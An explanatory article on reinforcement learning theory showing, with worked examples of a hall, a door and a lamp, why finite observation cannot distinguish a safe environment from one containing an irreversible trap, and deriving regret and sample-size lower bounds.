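# Why finite observation can fail to tell a safe environment from a lethal one

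## What does it mean for a safe and a lethal environment to look the same?

Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies agents that learn by acting. The agent, a program or a robot, starts without full knowledge of its surroundings, tries things, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and changes its behaviour to collect more. This works badly where some mistake is final. The agent may be in either of two possible worlds, one harmless and one containing an irreversible disaster, and everything it sees may fit both equally well until the disaster happens. Most of what researchers know about this problem consists of theorems, so the terms need careful definition.

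### The loop and its vocabulary

At each time step t, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, here always a number between 0 and 1. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses a very general form of this loop. The *trace* (called the "history" in many papers) is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. For a cleaning robot, it might begin "forward, clear floor, 0.2; forward, wall, 0". A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, for every possible trace. One example is "turn left after a wall, otherwise go forward". An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward for every trace and action. This definition is broad enough to include an environment from the paper in which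 the agent earns 1 if its action is the word "prime" or "composite" and that word correctly describes the number of the current time step, and 0 otherwise.

A policy π and an environment ν together fix the probability of every trace, as a product with two factors per step:

P(trace) = ∏ₖ π(actionₖ | trace before k) × ν(observationₖ, rewardₖ | trace before k, actionₖ)

The π factors depend only on the trace. The agent has no other access to the environment, so after the same trace it acts the same way (or with the same probabilities) whichever environment it is in.

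In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the latest observation contains everything relevant to what can happen next, so it is called the state. A board game in which only the current position matters is an MDP. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only signals from the states. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a supermarket shopper who cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember. Any environment becomes a POMDP if we take whole traces as its states, though it usually has infinitely many of them.

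A *trap* is a state, or a set of states, that the agent cannot leave and in which it loses most of its long-run value: the foot of the cliff, for a robot that has driven over the edge. Both conditions matter, since a room with no exit that pays full reward forever is not a trap. An environment is *lethal* if some action available to the agent leads to a trap. It is *ergodic* if the agent can get from every state to every other, so that no mistake is final. Video games are like this for a learning program, which loses, finds itself back at the start and plays again. In an ergodic MDP, Cohen and colleagues write, "there is no such thing as real danger". (Usage varies. Leike reserves "ergodic" for environments in which every policy eventually gets everywhere, and says "weakly communicating" when some policy can. The looser sense is enough here.)

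*Regret* is the value of the best policy for the true environment minus the value the agent obtains, where value means expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted. An agent that earns 0.5 per step where it could have earned 1 has a regret of 0.5 per step. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. The comparison has to start at step 1. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of general reinforcement learners, points out that once the agent is in a trap, no policy does better than any other. The agent would therefore have no regret if the comparison started from its current state.

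### Why explore at all?

An agent usually has to try an action to find out what it does. Faced with two slot machines of unknown payout, it must pull both levers to learn which is better, and keep pulling the one that looks worse for a while, since a few bad draws may be luck. In an ergodic environment, this can only waste time.

If an environment contains a trap, the action that would teach the agent about it may be its last. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "safe exploration" among five practical research problems and gives the example of a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Leike wrote in the same year that the learning algorithms of the time learned about bad states only by visiting them, and that some mistakes have to be avoided with no training examples at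 all. Humans avoid such mistakes through reflexes and upbringing, which give them knowledge they did not gather by trial. Safe exploration therefore requires every intermediate policy to be safe as well as the final one, as *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) states.

### The door

An agent stands in a hall. At each step it can stay, for a reward of 0.5, or open a door and enter the room behind it. In the safe world, the room gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent can leave at any time. In the lethal world, the room gives a reward of 0 forever, and the door does not open from the inside. The door looks the same from the hall in both worlds.

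Suppose the run lasts 100 steps and the step on which the agent opens the door counts as a step in the room. The best possible total is then 100 in the safe world and 50 in the lethal one.

| Policy | Total, safe world | Regret, safe world | Total, lethal world | Regret, lethal world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Open at step 41 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Open at step 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

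Until the agent opens the door, the trace repeats "stay, hall, 0.5", and any such trace has the same probability in both worlds. Suppose a policy opens the door with probability 0.01 at each step. The probability of forty stays in a row is then 0.99⁴⁰, about 0.67, in both worlds, because every ν factor in the product equals 1 and only the policy's factors affect the result. Forty steps in the hall are therefore no evidence about the room, and the agent's odds between the two worlds are the same at step 40 as they were at step 1.

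Kosoy uses a similar example. In one environment, an agent earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but taking action b even once leaves it in a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment is the same except that a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to risk the trap on its first move. In the door example, the agent can survive in both environments by staying where it is, but it forgoes half the reward that the safe room would have given.

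### Alike for how long, and under which policies?

Two environments are *observationally equivalent* when they give every trace of a stated kind the same probability. Stating the kind means specifying a time limit and a set of policies, and omitting either causes much confusion.

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, calls two environments m-equivalent if they have the same actions and observations (with reward as part of the observation) and if, under every policy, each trace of up to m turns has the same probability in both. The two door worlds are not even 1-equivalent, because the policy "open at once" produces a 1 in one and a 0 in the other. If the only policy considered is "always stay", they are equivalent for every m. If it is "open at step 41", they are equivalent up to step 40 and differ from then on.

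If two environments are equivalent under *all* policies for m steps, the agent loses nothing during those steps by not knowing which one it is in. Rewards are part of the trace, so every policy earns the same in both, and no experiment could tell them apart within those steps. If they were equivalent under all policies for all time, no policy would ever fare differently in them, so it wouldn't matter which one the agent was in. A safe environment and a lethal one must therefore differ under *some* policy, provided the agent sees its rewards. In the hall, the policies that reveal the difference are exactly the ones that open the door.

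*Total variation distance* is the largest difference in the probability of the same event under two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose the agent again opens the door with probability 0.01 per step, for up to 100 steps. The probability that it opens the door at some point is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. This is both the total variation distance between the traces of the two worlds and the probability that the agent ends up in the trap if the world is lethal. A policy that opens the door less often lowers both.

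*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that check a controller's proposed actions before a machine carries them out. It defines a separate distance for each of the two ideas. One measures how much the information gathered by a fixed policy differs between two hypotheses, and the other is the largest such distance that any admissible policy could reach. Admissible policies in this setting probe before the risky action is taken, so if the largest distance is zero, no test before the decision will help, even though the action itself would reveal the truth. In the hall, the largest distance is 1 over all policies but 0 over those that keep the door shut.

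Ordinary learning guarantees tend to cover only one policy. Leike proves that a Bayesian learner (one that starts with probabilities over environments and updates them on the trace) comes to estimate the value of the policy it follows correctly, provided that the true environment is among those it considers. Leike also states that no similar guarantee holds for actions the agent does not take. An agent that always stays will correctly forecast 0.5 per step forever in both worlds.

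### Three sources of ambiguity

**An action never tried.** The door example is a case of this. The agent sees exactly where it is, and each of the two worlds is a plain MDP, but the agent doesn't know what one action does. If the hall had ten doors and the agent had opened nine without harm, the trace would still contain nothing about the tenth unless something connected the doors, such as the same builder or the same kind of lock. People would normally assume a connection, often rightly, but that assumption doesn't come from the trace.

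An agent can know all the rules of its environment and still be unable to tell a safe state from a lethal one. For example, a building has two identical halls, and a fair coin decides where the agent starts. The door in the east hall leads to a room with a reward of 1 per step. The door in the west hall leads to a room with a reward of 0 and no way out. Staying in either hall gives 0.5 per step. The agent knows all this but not which hall it is in. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) shows that knowing the dynamics does not remove the loss in such a case. If two hidden states have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and choosing the wrong one of two actions loses Δ₁ in the first state and Δ₂ in the second, even the best policy falls short of a fully informed agent by the smaller of p₁Δ₁ and p₂Δ₂. Here the actions are opening the door now and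 staying forever, and each loses 0.5 per step in one of the halls, so the unavoidable loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per step. If the agent starts in the west hall only one time in ten, the unavoidable loss falls to 0.05 per step. The agent achieves this by opening the door, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of being trapped.

The same result shows when ambiguity is harmless. If the reward in the good room is lowered from 1 to 0.4, staying is best in both halls, so the agent can choose the best action even though it still doesn't know which hall it is in.

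Producing the same *signal* is different from producing the same *trace*. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives an example in which two states produce the same observation, and reaching the goal requires both action a and action b. A deterministic policy that uses only the current observation must act the same way in both states, so it reaches the goal with probability 0. Memory can solve this problem. An agent that remembers entering the east hall through a red corridor knows where it is, but an agent that woke up in the hall has no earlier observations to use.

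**A danger may start only after a delay or a trigger.** Here the agent has opened the door, perhaps many times. In both worlds, the room gives a reward of 1 and the agent comes and goes freely. But in the lethal world, on the agent's 1,001st step inside, the door locks and the reward drops to 0 for good. These two worlds are 1,000-equivalent in Armstrong's strong sense, so nothing the agent could do in its first 1,000 steps, including careful testing of the room, would tell them apart. The danger could also depend on a trigger instead of a step count. For example, the door might lock when the hall light goes out, and so far the light has always been on.

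Rare opportunities make this worse. A common way to explore is to act at random with a small probability that shrinks over time, for instance 1/t at step t. Such an agent makes infinitely many random moves, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues note that it may still miss dynamics that are visible only at exponentially rare moments. If some feature of the room is visible only to an agent that moves at random at step 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of random moves at all those steps combined is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

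Which of the three sources a case falls under depends partly on how we describe it. Armstrong proves that for any POMDP and any finite number of turns, there is a deterministic POMDP, random only in its initial state, that an agent cannot tell from the original within those turns. The general construction preserves the probability of every trace within those turns, though it can use far more states than necessary (488,281,250 for a five-state example where eight would do). We can similarly describe the untried door as a case of hidden state, in which a coin flipped before step 1 decides what kind of room is behind the door. An agent in the hall that describes its uncertainty this way still has to open the door to learn how the coin landed.

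## Why can no finite trace prove an unknown environment safe?

The problem shown by the two door worlds is general. Every safe environment has lethal counterparts that would have produced the same trace, and constructing one is easy.

### Building the lethal copy

Take any safe environment μ and any finite trace that an agent could produce in it. Suppose the agent has never tried some available action a.

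1. Define a second environment, ν. Until the agent takes a, ν gives every observation and reward the same probability as μ does.
2. From the moment the agent takes a, ν returns a reward of 0 at every step, whatever the agent does. If the agent could have gone on earning well without a, this is a trap, so ν is lethal.
3. Now compare the probability of the trace in the two environments, under any policy. As in the hall, the policy's factors in the product are the same in both. The environment's factors are also the same, because the trace doesn't contain a. The trace therefore has the same probability in μ and in ν.
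4. The same reasoning covers every trace without a. So whatever the policy, the chance that the agent takes a for the first time at a given moment is equal in both environments.

Let q be the probability that the agent takes a during the run. The agent is trapped with probability q in ν and misses whatever a offers with probability 1 − q in μ. No policy can make q large in μ and small in ν. The agent avoids this tradeoff only if a offers nothing that the other actions don't, in which case it can leave a alone without losing anything.

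Suppose the hall has ten doors, each either safe or lethal independently of the others. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible worlds. An agent that opens nine doors unharmed has ruled out 1,022 of them, and the remaining two differ only in the tenth door. An agent that opened every door to make sure would survive in only one of the 1,024 worlds.

Trying every action once doesn't prove an environment safe, because its response to an action may depend on the whole trace. We can define ν so that it copies μ until the agent takes a for the 1,001st time, or takes a directly after some unusual sequence of other actions. Every finite trace leaves out some such occasion. The copy creates a dilemma only if the agent's choices affect the outcome. If ν kills the agent at step 1,001 whatever the agent does, every policy fares equally badly from then on, so the possibility gives the agent no reason to prefer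 one action over another.

It is fair to object that these copies are contrived. The proof shows that they exist and gives no reason to think them likely, so it has no force against an agent that may assume them away. It does show that the assumption has to come from somewhere other than the trace. (Cohen and colleagues use a copy that hides a reward instead of a disaster, for a different purpose.)

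The difficulty is specific to learners that act. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) contrast it with the comparably easy problem of passive prediction, where the learner's guesses don't affect what happens next. A weather forecaster who gets Tuesday wrong still sees Wednesday's weather. A learner that acts doesn't know its environment at the start, so it can reach the best long-run reward only if the environment lets it recover from its first mistakes.

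### How much does the agent lose?

Suppose the agent at the single door opens it at once with probability p and otherwise stays in the hall forever. In the safe world, the best policy earns 1 per step and the agent earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 on average, so its regret is 0.5(1 − p) per step. In the lethal world, the best policy earns 0.5 per step and the agent earns (1 − p) × 0.5 on average, so its regret is 0.5p per step.

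As p rises, the first number falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.5, where both are 0.25. This is the *minimax regret*, the lowest worst-case regret that any choice of p can achieve. It adds up to 25 over 100 steps and 250 over 1,000.

Waiting does not let the agent keep its regret low in both worlds. In a run of 100 steps, an agent that opens the door at step k has a regret of 0.5(k − 1) in the safe world and 0.5(101 − k) in the lethal one, which add up to 50 for every k. Never opening the door gives 50 and 0, which have the same sum. A policy that chooses the moment at random only mixes these cases, and one that leaves the good room again does worse. So every policy has a regret of at least 25 in one of the two worlds.

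An agent that always opens the door at step 51 has a regret of 25 in both worlds, the same as one that tosses a coin at step 1. But in the lethal world the patient agent is certain to end in the trap, while the coin-tosser has an even chance of avoiding it. Their regret is equal because the patient agent collects 25 in the hall first, so anyone who values survival for its own sake needs a different measure.

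The general formula follows in the same way. Let G be the gain that the agent forgoes by not acting in the safe world, and L the loss that it suffers by acting in the lethal world. Its regrets are (1 − p)G and pL. They are equal at p = G/(G + L), and the minimax regret is

GL/(G + L)

In the hall, G is 1 minus the reward for staying and L is the reward for staying, so changing that one reward changes both stakes:

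| Reward for staying | G | L | Best p | Minimax regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Ignorance is expensive when both stakes are large. If the hall already pays 0.99, the agent can almost ignore the door.

If we drop the rule that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and raise L to 50 while keeping G at 0.5, the best p falls to about 0.01 and the minimax regret rises to about 0.495. As L grows further, the minimax regret approaches G, because the agent should almost never open the door and so, in the safe world, misses nearly all of the room's reward.

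Still, p never reaches 0. An agent that maximizes its worst-case *reward*, instead of minimizing its worst-case regret, stays in the hall forever because staying guarantees 0.5 in both worlds. For every untried action, though, there is a copy of the environment in which that action is lethal. An agent that took all these copies seriously and followed this rule would never try anything new while it had a tolerable alternative, even though the rule looks sensible for one door.

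Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a similar result without any trap. In their model, an agent sees an input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means running an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Abstaining reveals nothing about what that reward would have been. The agent knows that committing is good at one familiar input, the origin, and that the reward for committing changes by at most c for each unit of distance between inputs.

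Suppose the run lasts T rounds and every input lies at distance T from the origin. Two reward functions are compatible with everything the agent knows. Committing earns 1 everywhere under the first, while under the second it earns 1 at the origin and 1 − cT at distance T. With c = 1 and T = 100, an agent that never commits has a regret of 100 under the first function, and an agent that commits even once has a regret of at least 99 under the second. The agent must decide whether to commit for the first time without any evidence about which function is true. If each is equally likely, its expected regret is at least 50 if it never commits and at least 49.5 if it ever does. Both bounds grow linearly with T.

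The agent in this model can carry on normally after a mistake, but it can't recover the loss, because one commitment loses about as much as the agent could gain over the whole run. The argument requires an error too large to make up for, and a trap is one way to produce one.

Liaw and Plaut also show that if the average distance of the inputs from the origin is infinite, then under some reward function, any algorithm that ignores the danger and always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. The average can be infinite when very distant inputs are rare, but not rare enough to keep it finite. The proof extends to algorithms that commit in the first round with some fixed probability. Standard algorithms for such problems begin by trying every option at least once.

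### When no action is safe

In Kosoy's pair of MDPs, no action is safe in both. The agent starts in state s₁, and the trap is s₂. In the first MDP, action a is safe and action b leads to s₂. The second MDP swaps the two actions.

Suppose the agent first takes action a with probability q and action b with probability 1 − q. Over T steps, its regret is at least (1 − q)T in the first MDP and at least qT in the second. These bounds add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the MDPs. Choosing the first action by a fair coin toss gives a regret of T/2 in both, which matches the formula GL/(G + L) when both stakes are 1 per step. Over 100 steps, the regret is 50, twice as much as in the hall.

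In this example, the agent always sees which state it is in, but it doesn't know where each action leads, and observing s₁ more closely won't tell it. Better sensors would help only if they detected something about an action's consequences in advance, such as a drop behind the door. The two MDPs would then no longer produce the same first observation.

There are only two candidate environments, and the agent's first action reveals which one is real. If the agent survives that action, it can behave perfectly from then on, so slow learning is not the problem either.

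This pair is the standard example of a class of environments that is not *learnable*. A class is learnable if there is one way of acting whose regret per step goes to zero in every member as the agent's horizon grows. (The agent may adjust its policy to the length of the horizon, but not to the environment, which it doesn't know.) In this pair, the regret per step is at least 1/2 in one member however long the run is, which is what "linear regret" means. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explanatory post, gives the same example and calls the two outcomes Heaven and Hell. Liaw and Plaut describe a harsher "Heaven or Hell problem" in which one action has unlimited positive reward, the other has unlimited negative reward, and the agent again can only guess.

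Adding environments to a class can't make it learnable, since the agent has to do well in all of them. Any class that contains the pair is therefore unlearnable, including the class of all MDPs with two states and two actions. The post also states a theorem that a countable class (one whose members can be put in a numbered list) is learnable if every finite subset of it is. Infinite size alone therefore can't make a countable class unlearnable, because some finite subset must already be unlearnable.

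For environments in general, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) states the consequence flatly: because of traps, regret bounds are impossible.

### Refutation without confirmation

Computer scientists call "nothing bad ever happens" a *safety property*. Alpern and Schneider (1985) define the term formally for programs in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such runs. A property is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run inside the set. One of their examples is mutual exclusion, which forbids two processes from being in their critical sections (code that only one of them may execute at a time) simultaneously. If both are in their critical sections at step 500, the run has broken the rule, and nothing after that step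 can repair it.

A finite trace can therefore refute a safety property, but it can confirm one only if *every* continuation also satisfies the property. No finite trace confirms "nothing bad ever happens" while the bad event is still possible, because the event could occur at the next step.

The paper's second definition leads to the same conclusion. A *liveness property* is one that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy, such as "the program eventually terminates". Alpern and Schneider informally describe liveness as something good eventually happening, but their formal definition doesn't require the thing to be good. "The door eventually locks" also fits the definition, so it can't be ruled out by observing an unlocked door, however long the observation lasts.

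A finite trace can confirm a safety property that has a deadline. For example, 100 steps without a disaster confirm the property "no disaster occurs in the first 100 steps", but only for that run. Saying that the environment is safe is a much stronger claim, because it also covers actions that the agent never takes. An agent that stays in the hall forever produces an infinite trace with no bad events in both the lethal world and the safe one, so even that trace can't show whether the room is safe.

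Refuting a safety claim can do more harm here than it does for most programs. A programmer who doubts the claim "this program never crashes" can try to crash it, then restart it and fix the fault. The violation is still irremediable in the formal sense, because that run will always be one that crashed, but the programmer loses only a few minutes. An agent that refutes "this environment contains no trap" by its own experience is already in a trap and cannot get out. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) suggests that theoretical work on irreversible harm is so limited because it is unclear how to model an agent that learns about new actions without trying them.

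The agent may not even be able to refute the claim that its environment is safe. Suppose it opens the door and receives a reward of 0 for fifty steps. The room could be a trap, or it could start giving reward again at step 51. "This room never gives reward again" is a safety property, so a finite trace can refute it but not confirm it. The claim that a disaster refutes safety therefore assumes either that the agent or an onlooker can recognize the disaster, such as a robot breaking into pieces, or that there are few enough possible environments for a single 0 to show that the room is a trap.

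### Does it help to know how large the environment is?

Edward Moore proved a version of the copying argument for finite machines in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines are black boxes with finitely many internal states, and the experimenter feeds in inputs and sees only the outputs. Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same outputs, although a further experiment could tell the two apart. This holds even if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine.

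The proof again uses a delayed difference. If the longest run in the experiment has k inputs, a second machine with a counter can imitate the first for k inputs and then output something else. The counter requires extra states, so imitating a three-state machine for 1,000 inputs this way takes roughly 3,000 states.

So an experimenter who knows that the machine has at most n states can rule out the long counters, which makes some finite traces conclusive. Suppose a room may lock on the agent's 1,001st step inside, but the environment is deterministic and has at most 100 states. If the agent repeats one action, the environment must return to an earlier state within 100 steps and then repeat the same cycle, so anything that will ever happen under that action has already happened. If the room hasn't locked after 100 repetitions, it never will as long as the agent keeps repeating that action.

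A bound on the number of states also limits how long a test has to be. Suppose two deterministic machines have at most n states each and some experiment can tell them apart. Put all the states of both machines, at most 2n, into one pool and sort them into groups by their current output. Then split any group whose members one further input would send into different groups, and repeat. Each round creates at least one new group or else changes nothing, in which case no later round will change anything either. There can be no more than 2n groups, so the process ends within 2n − 1 rounds. If any test separates the two machines, one with at most 2n − 1 inputs does. For machines of up to 20 states, that means 39 inputs. (Random environments need repeated tests, since each one then gives only noisy evidence.)

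Knowing that a short test exists doesn't help the agent in the hall, because if the environment is lethal, the agent can't survive the test. Both door worlds have just two states, the hall and the room, and both of Kosoy's MDPs also have two. The separating test is a single action, which is opening the door in the door worlds and taking the first action in the MDPs.

An experimenter with many candidate machines needs a series of tests, and each one may leave the machine in a state from which the next test no longer works. Resetting the machine to its starting state before each test would solve this, and much of reinforcement learning theory assumes such resets by dividing the run into *episodes*. With resets, the agent in the hall can open the door once, fall into the trap, and avoid the door in the next episode. Kosoy points out that, when applied to a spacecraft or to surgery, the guarantees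 of most known methods assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Algorithms that set aside some of their moves for random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Resets may not be enough either, because the number of possible tests can be enormous. The usual example is a *combination lock*, a POMDP in which the agent has to enter one particular sequence of actions. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the actions to the lock's dials. The observations are uninformative, so the agent learns only at the end whether the whole sequence was right. With A actions at each of m dials, this is equivalent to a bandit problem with Aᵐ arms, one for each possible sequence. A lock with 20 dials and two positions per dial has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences.

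The version of the lock in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) has only two hidden states at each step, which we can read as "correct so far" and "already wrong". Entering the combination of one of two given locks is enough to tell them apart, but the agent has about a million candidates, and each failed attempt rules out only one. If the lock resets after every attempt, the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average. If a wrong sequence jams the lock and there is no reset, the agent has one attempt, with a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of success.

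In the lethal version, the hidden sequence sets off a disaster. An agent that has entered 1,000 different sequences without harm still has 1,047,576 to try before it can call the lock safe, and if one of them is lethal, trying them all will set off the disaster. An agent that enters sequences at random has only about a 0.1 percent chance of hitting the lethal one in 1,000 attempts, but those low odds don't protect an agent whose task happens to require that sequence.

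In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) regard environments like the lock as pathological. They prove that if the observations always carry some information about the hidden state, the number of episodes a learner needs no longer grows exponentially with episode length. But their learner gets a fresh start after every failure.

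## How much observation is enough when the environments differ slightly?

In the door example, the hall looks the same in both worlds. Real dangers often give some sign in advance, even if faint. Suppose a lamp hangs beside the door, and at each step it is on with probability 0.5 in the safe world and 0.6 in the lethal one. An agent that watches the lamp learns something about the room without entering it, so waiting now helps. The time it has to wait depends on how different the two worlds look and on the error rate we will accept.

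### The two-point bound

Suppose the agent watches for a while and then either opens the door or gives up on it for good. Let a be the probability that it opens the door in the lethal world, and b the probability that it refuses to open the door in the safe one. Let d be the total variation distance between what it sees before deciding in one world and in the other. Whatever rule the agent follows,

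a + b + d ≥ 1

The proof is short.

1. The agent opens the door with probability 1 − b in the safe world and with probability a in the lethal one.
2. Its decision depends only on what it has seen, and perhaps on a coin toss that works the same way in both worlds. By the definition of total variation distance, no event of this kind can differ in probability between the two worlds by more than d.
3. "The agent opens the door" is such an event, so (1 − b) − a ≤ d. Rearranging gives the bound.

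If d = 0, the probabilities of the two mistakes add up to at least 1, as they did for the agent that had only the hall to look at. An agent that keeps its risk of entering the trap at 1% must then refuse the good room at least 99% of the time. If d = 0.3, the probabilities add up to at least 0.7, so the same agent must refuse the good room at least 69% of the time, and an agent that makes both mistakes equally often makes each at least 35% of the time. In the hall, either mistake loses 0.5 per step, so the larger of the two regrets is at least 0.25(1 − d) per step from the decision onwards. This bound is 0.25 when d = 0 and 0.175 when d = 0.3.

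Statisticians call this Le Cam's method, after Lucien Le Cam. It works for many problems because any solution can also serve as a test between two hypotheses. *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026), for example, applies it to estimating entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. An estimator accurate to within ε could distinguish two groups of distributions whose entropies are 2ε apart, so if no test can distinguish the groups, no estimator is that accurate. In a draft preprint from September 2026, Wan and colleagues state the bound for safety decisions, where a is the risk that a gate approves an unsafe action and b is the chance that it withholds a useful safe one.

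This bound on a + b cannot be improved, because the best test makes the sum exactly 1 − d. Under that test, the agent opens the door whenever its observations are more probable in the safe world than in the lethal one. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) uses to introduce total variation distance.

### Watching the lamp

After one look at the lamp, d is 0.1. The best rule is to open the door if the lamp is off, which gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.5. A second look raises d only to 0.11. After fifteen looks, d is about 0.31, and the best rule is to open the door if the lamp was on at most eight times. Under this rule, the agent enters the trap in 39% of lethal worlds and refuses the room in 30% of safe ones.

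For longer watches, the exact distance is awkward to calculate by hand, and a different measure is easier to use. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, D, compares how probable an observation is in the two worlds. We divide its probability in the safe world by its probability in the lethal one, take the natural logarithm, and average over what the agent would see in the safe world. For one look at the lamp,

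D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.5 × (−0.1823) + 0.5 × 0.2231 ≈ 0.0204

The probabilities of independent looks multiply, so their logarithms add, and n looks have a divergence of 0.0204n.

An inequality that Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published in the 1970s connects this number to the agent's mistakes. In the form that *Data-driven optimal stopping* (2023) gives, it implies

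a + b ≥ ½ e^(−D)

To prove it, let p and q be the probabilities of some sequence of lamp states in the safe and the lethal world. The overlap of the two distributions is the sum, over all sequences, of the smaller of p and q. It equals 1 − d, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) shows, and we already know that a + b is at least this large. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of √(pq) over all sequences is at most the overlap times the sum of the larger probabilities. The larger probabilities add up to at most 2, so the overlap is at least half of that square. The sum of √(pq) is also the average of √(q/p) in the safe world. The logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithms, which is −D/2, so the square of the sum is at least e^(−D).

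If a and b are both 1%, their sum is 0.02. The inequality then requires e^(−0.0204n) to be at most 0.04, so the agent needs at least ln 25 / 0.0204, or 158, independent looks after rounding up. The inequality also holds with the worlds exchanged, and *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) uses whichever direction gives the stronger bound. The exchanged version has a divergence of 0.0201 per look, which raises the minimum to 160. Pinsker's inequality, which is older and better known, would give a minimum of only about 95, and it gives no information once D reaches 2.

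These numbers are minimums, not recommendations, because the true requirement is higher. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) relies on the fact that a decision computed from data can't have a larger divergence than the data. If an agent opens the door 99% of the time in the safe world and 1% of the time in the lethal one, its decision has a divergence of 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.50, so it needs at least 221 looks. The best rule for a fixed number of looks is to open the door if the lamp was on less than about 55% of the time, and it needs roughly 540 looks before the chance of each mistake falls to 1%.

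The minimum from the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality still shows how the requirement grows:

| Lamp on in the lethal world | Both mistakes at 1% | Both at 0.1% | Both at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 158 | 271 | 609 |
| 51% | about 16,100 | about 27,600 | about 62,100 |
| 50.1% | about 1.6 million | about 2.8 million | about 6.2 million |

Making both kinds of mistake ten thousand times rarer only roughly quadruples the number of observations the agent needs. If the difference between the environments shrinks by a factor of ten, the agent needs about a hundred times as many observations, because the divergence is roughly twice the square of the difference.

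A bound on the sum a + b is a poor guide when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the agent accepts a 50% chance of missing the good room but only a one-in-a-million chance of entering the trap. The sum is then just above 0.5, so the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives a minimum of zero looks, while the argument from the divergence of the decision gives a minimum of 305 looks.

### Can clever looking help?

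Instead of only watching the lamp, an agent could look out of a window or listen at the door, and use each result to decide what to observe next. This helps it find the most informative observation, but it doesn't help if none of the available observations carry information about which environment the agent is in.

When the probability of a trace in one world is divided by its probability in the other, the policy's factors cancel, however the agent chooses, and only the factors for the results of its looks remain. The total divergence is therefore the expected number of looks at each object times the divergence of one look at it, summed over the objects. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses the same decomposition for an agent choosing among slot machines. If the view from the window is the same in both worlds, an agent that spends 40 of its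 100 looks there and the other 60 on the lamp gets a divergence of 60 × 0.0204, or about 1.2, compared with 2.0 if it had looked only at the lamp. If nothing it can look at differs between the worlds, the total is 0 however it chooses. Wan and colleagues show for one common model of noisy sensors that the distance an agent can reach by adaptive probing grows at most with the square root of the number of probes.

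This argument assumes that looks are independent within each world. Suppose there are two lamps, each on half the time in both worlds. They are independent in the safe world but always match in the lethal one. The agent learns nothing about which world it is in by looking at either lamp alone, but looking at both gives a distance of 0.5. The divergence of each look must therefore be calculated *given what the agent has already seen*. Dependence can also make further looks useless. If someone sets the single lamp before step 1 and never changes it, a thousand looks give the agent no more information than one, and d stays at 0.1.

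An agent that stops looking as soon as the evidence is strong enough can need fewer looks on average than one that fixes the number beforehand, but that average must still be at least 221.

### What a long safe record proves

Often there is no lamp, and the agent has only its record of nothing having gone wrong. Suppose each visit to the room carries the same unknown probability h of disaster, independently of the other visits. The probability of n safe visits is (1 − h)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on h, we look for the hazard at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

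(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − h) ≈ −3, so h ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − h) is close to −h when h is small. After 100 safe visits the upper bound is about 3%, and showing that the hazard is below one in a million takes about three million visits. (The 95% describes the method, which would give too low a bound in at most one case in twenty. It doesn't mean that the hazard is below 3/n with probability 95%, which would require a prior.)

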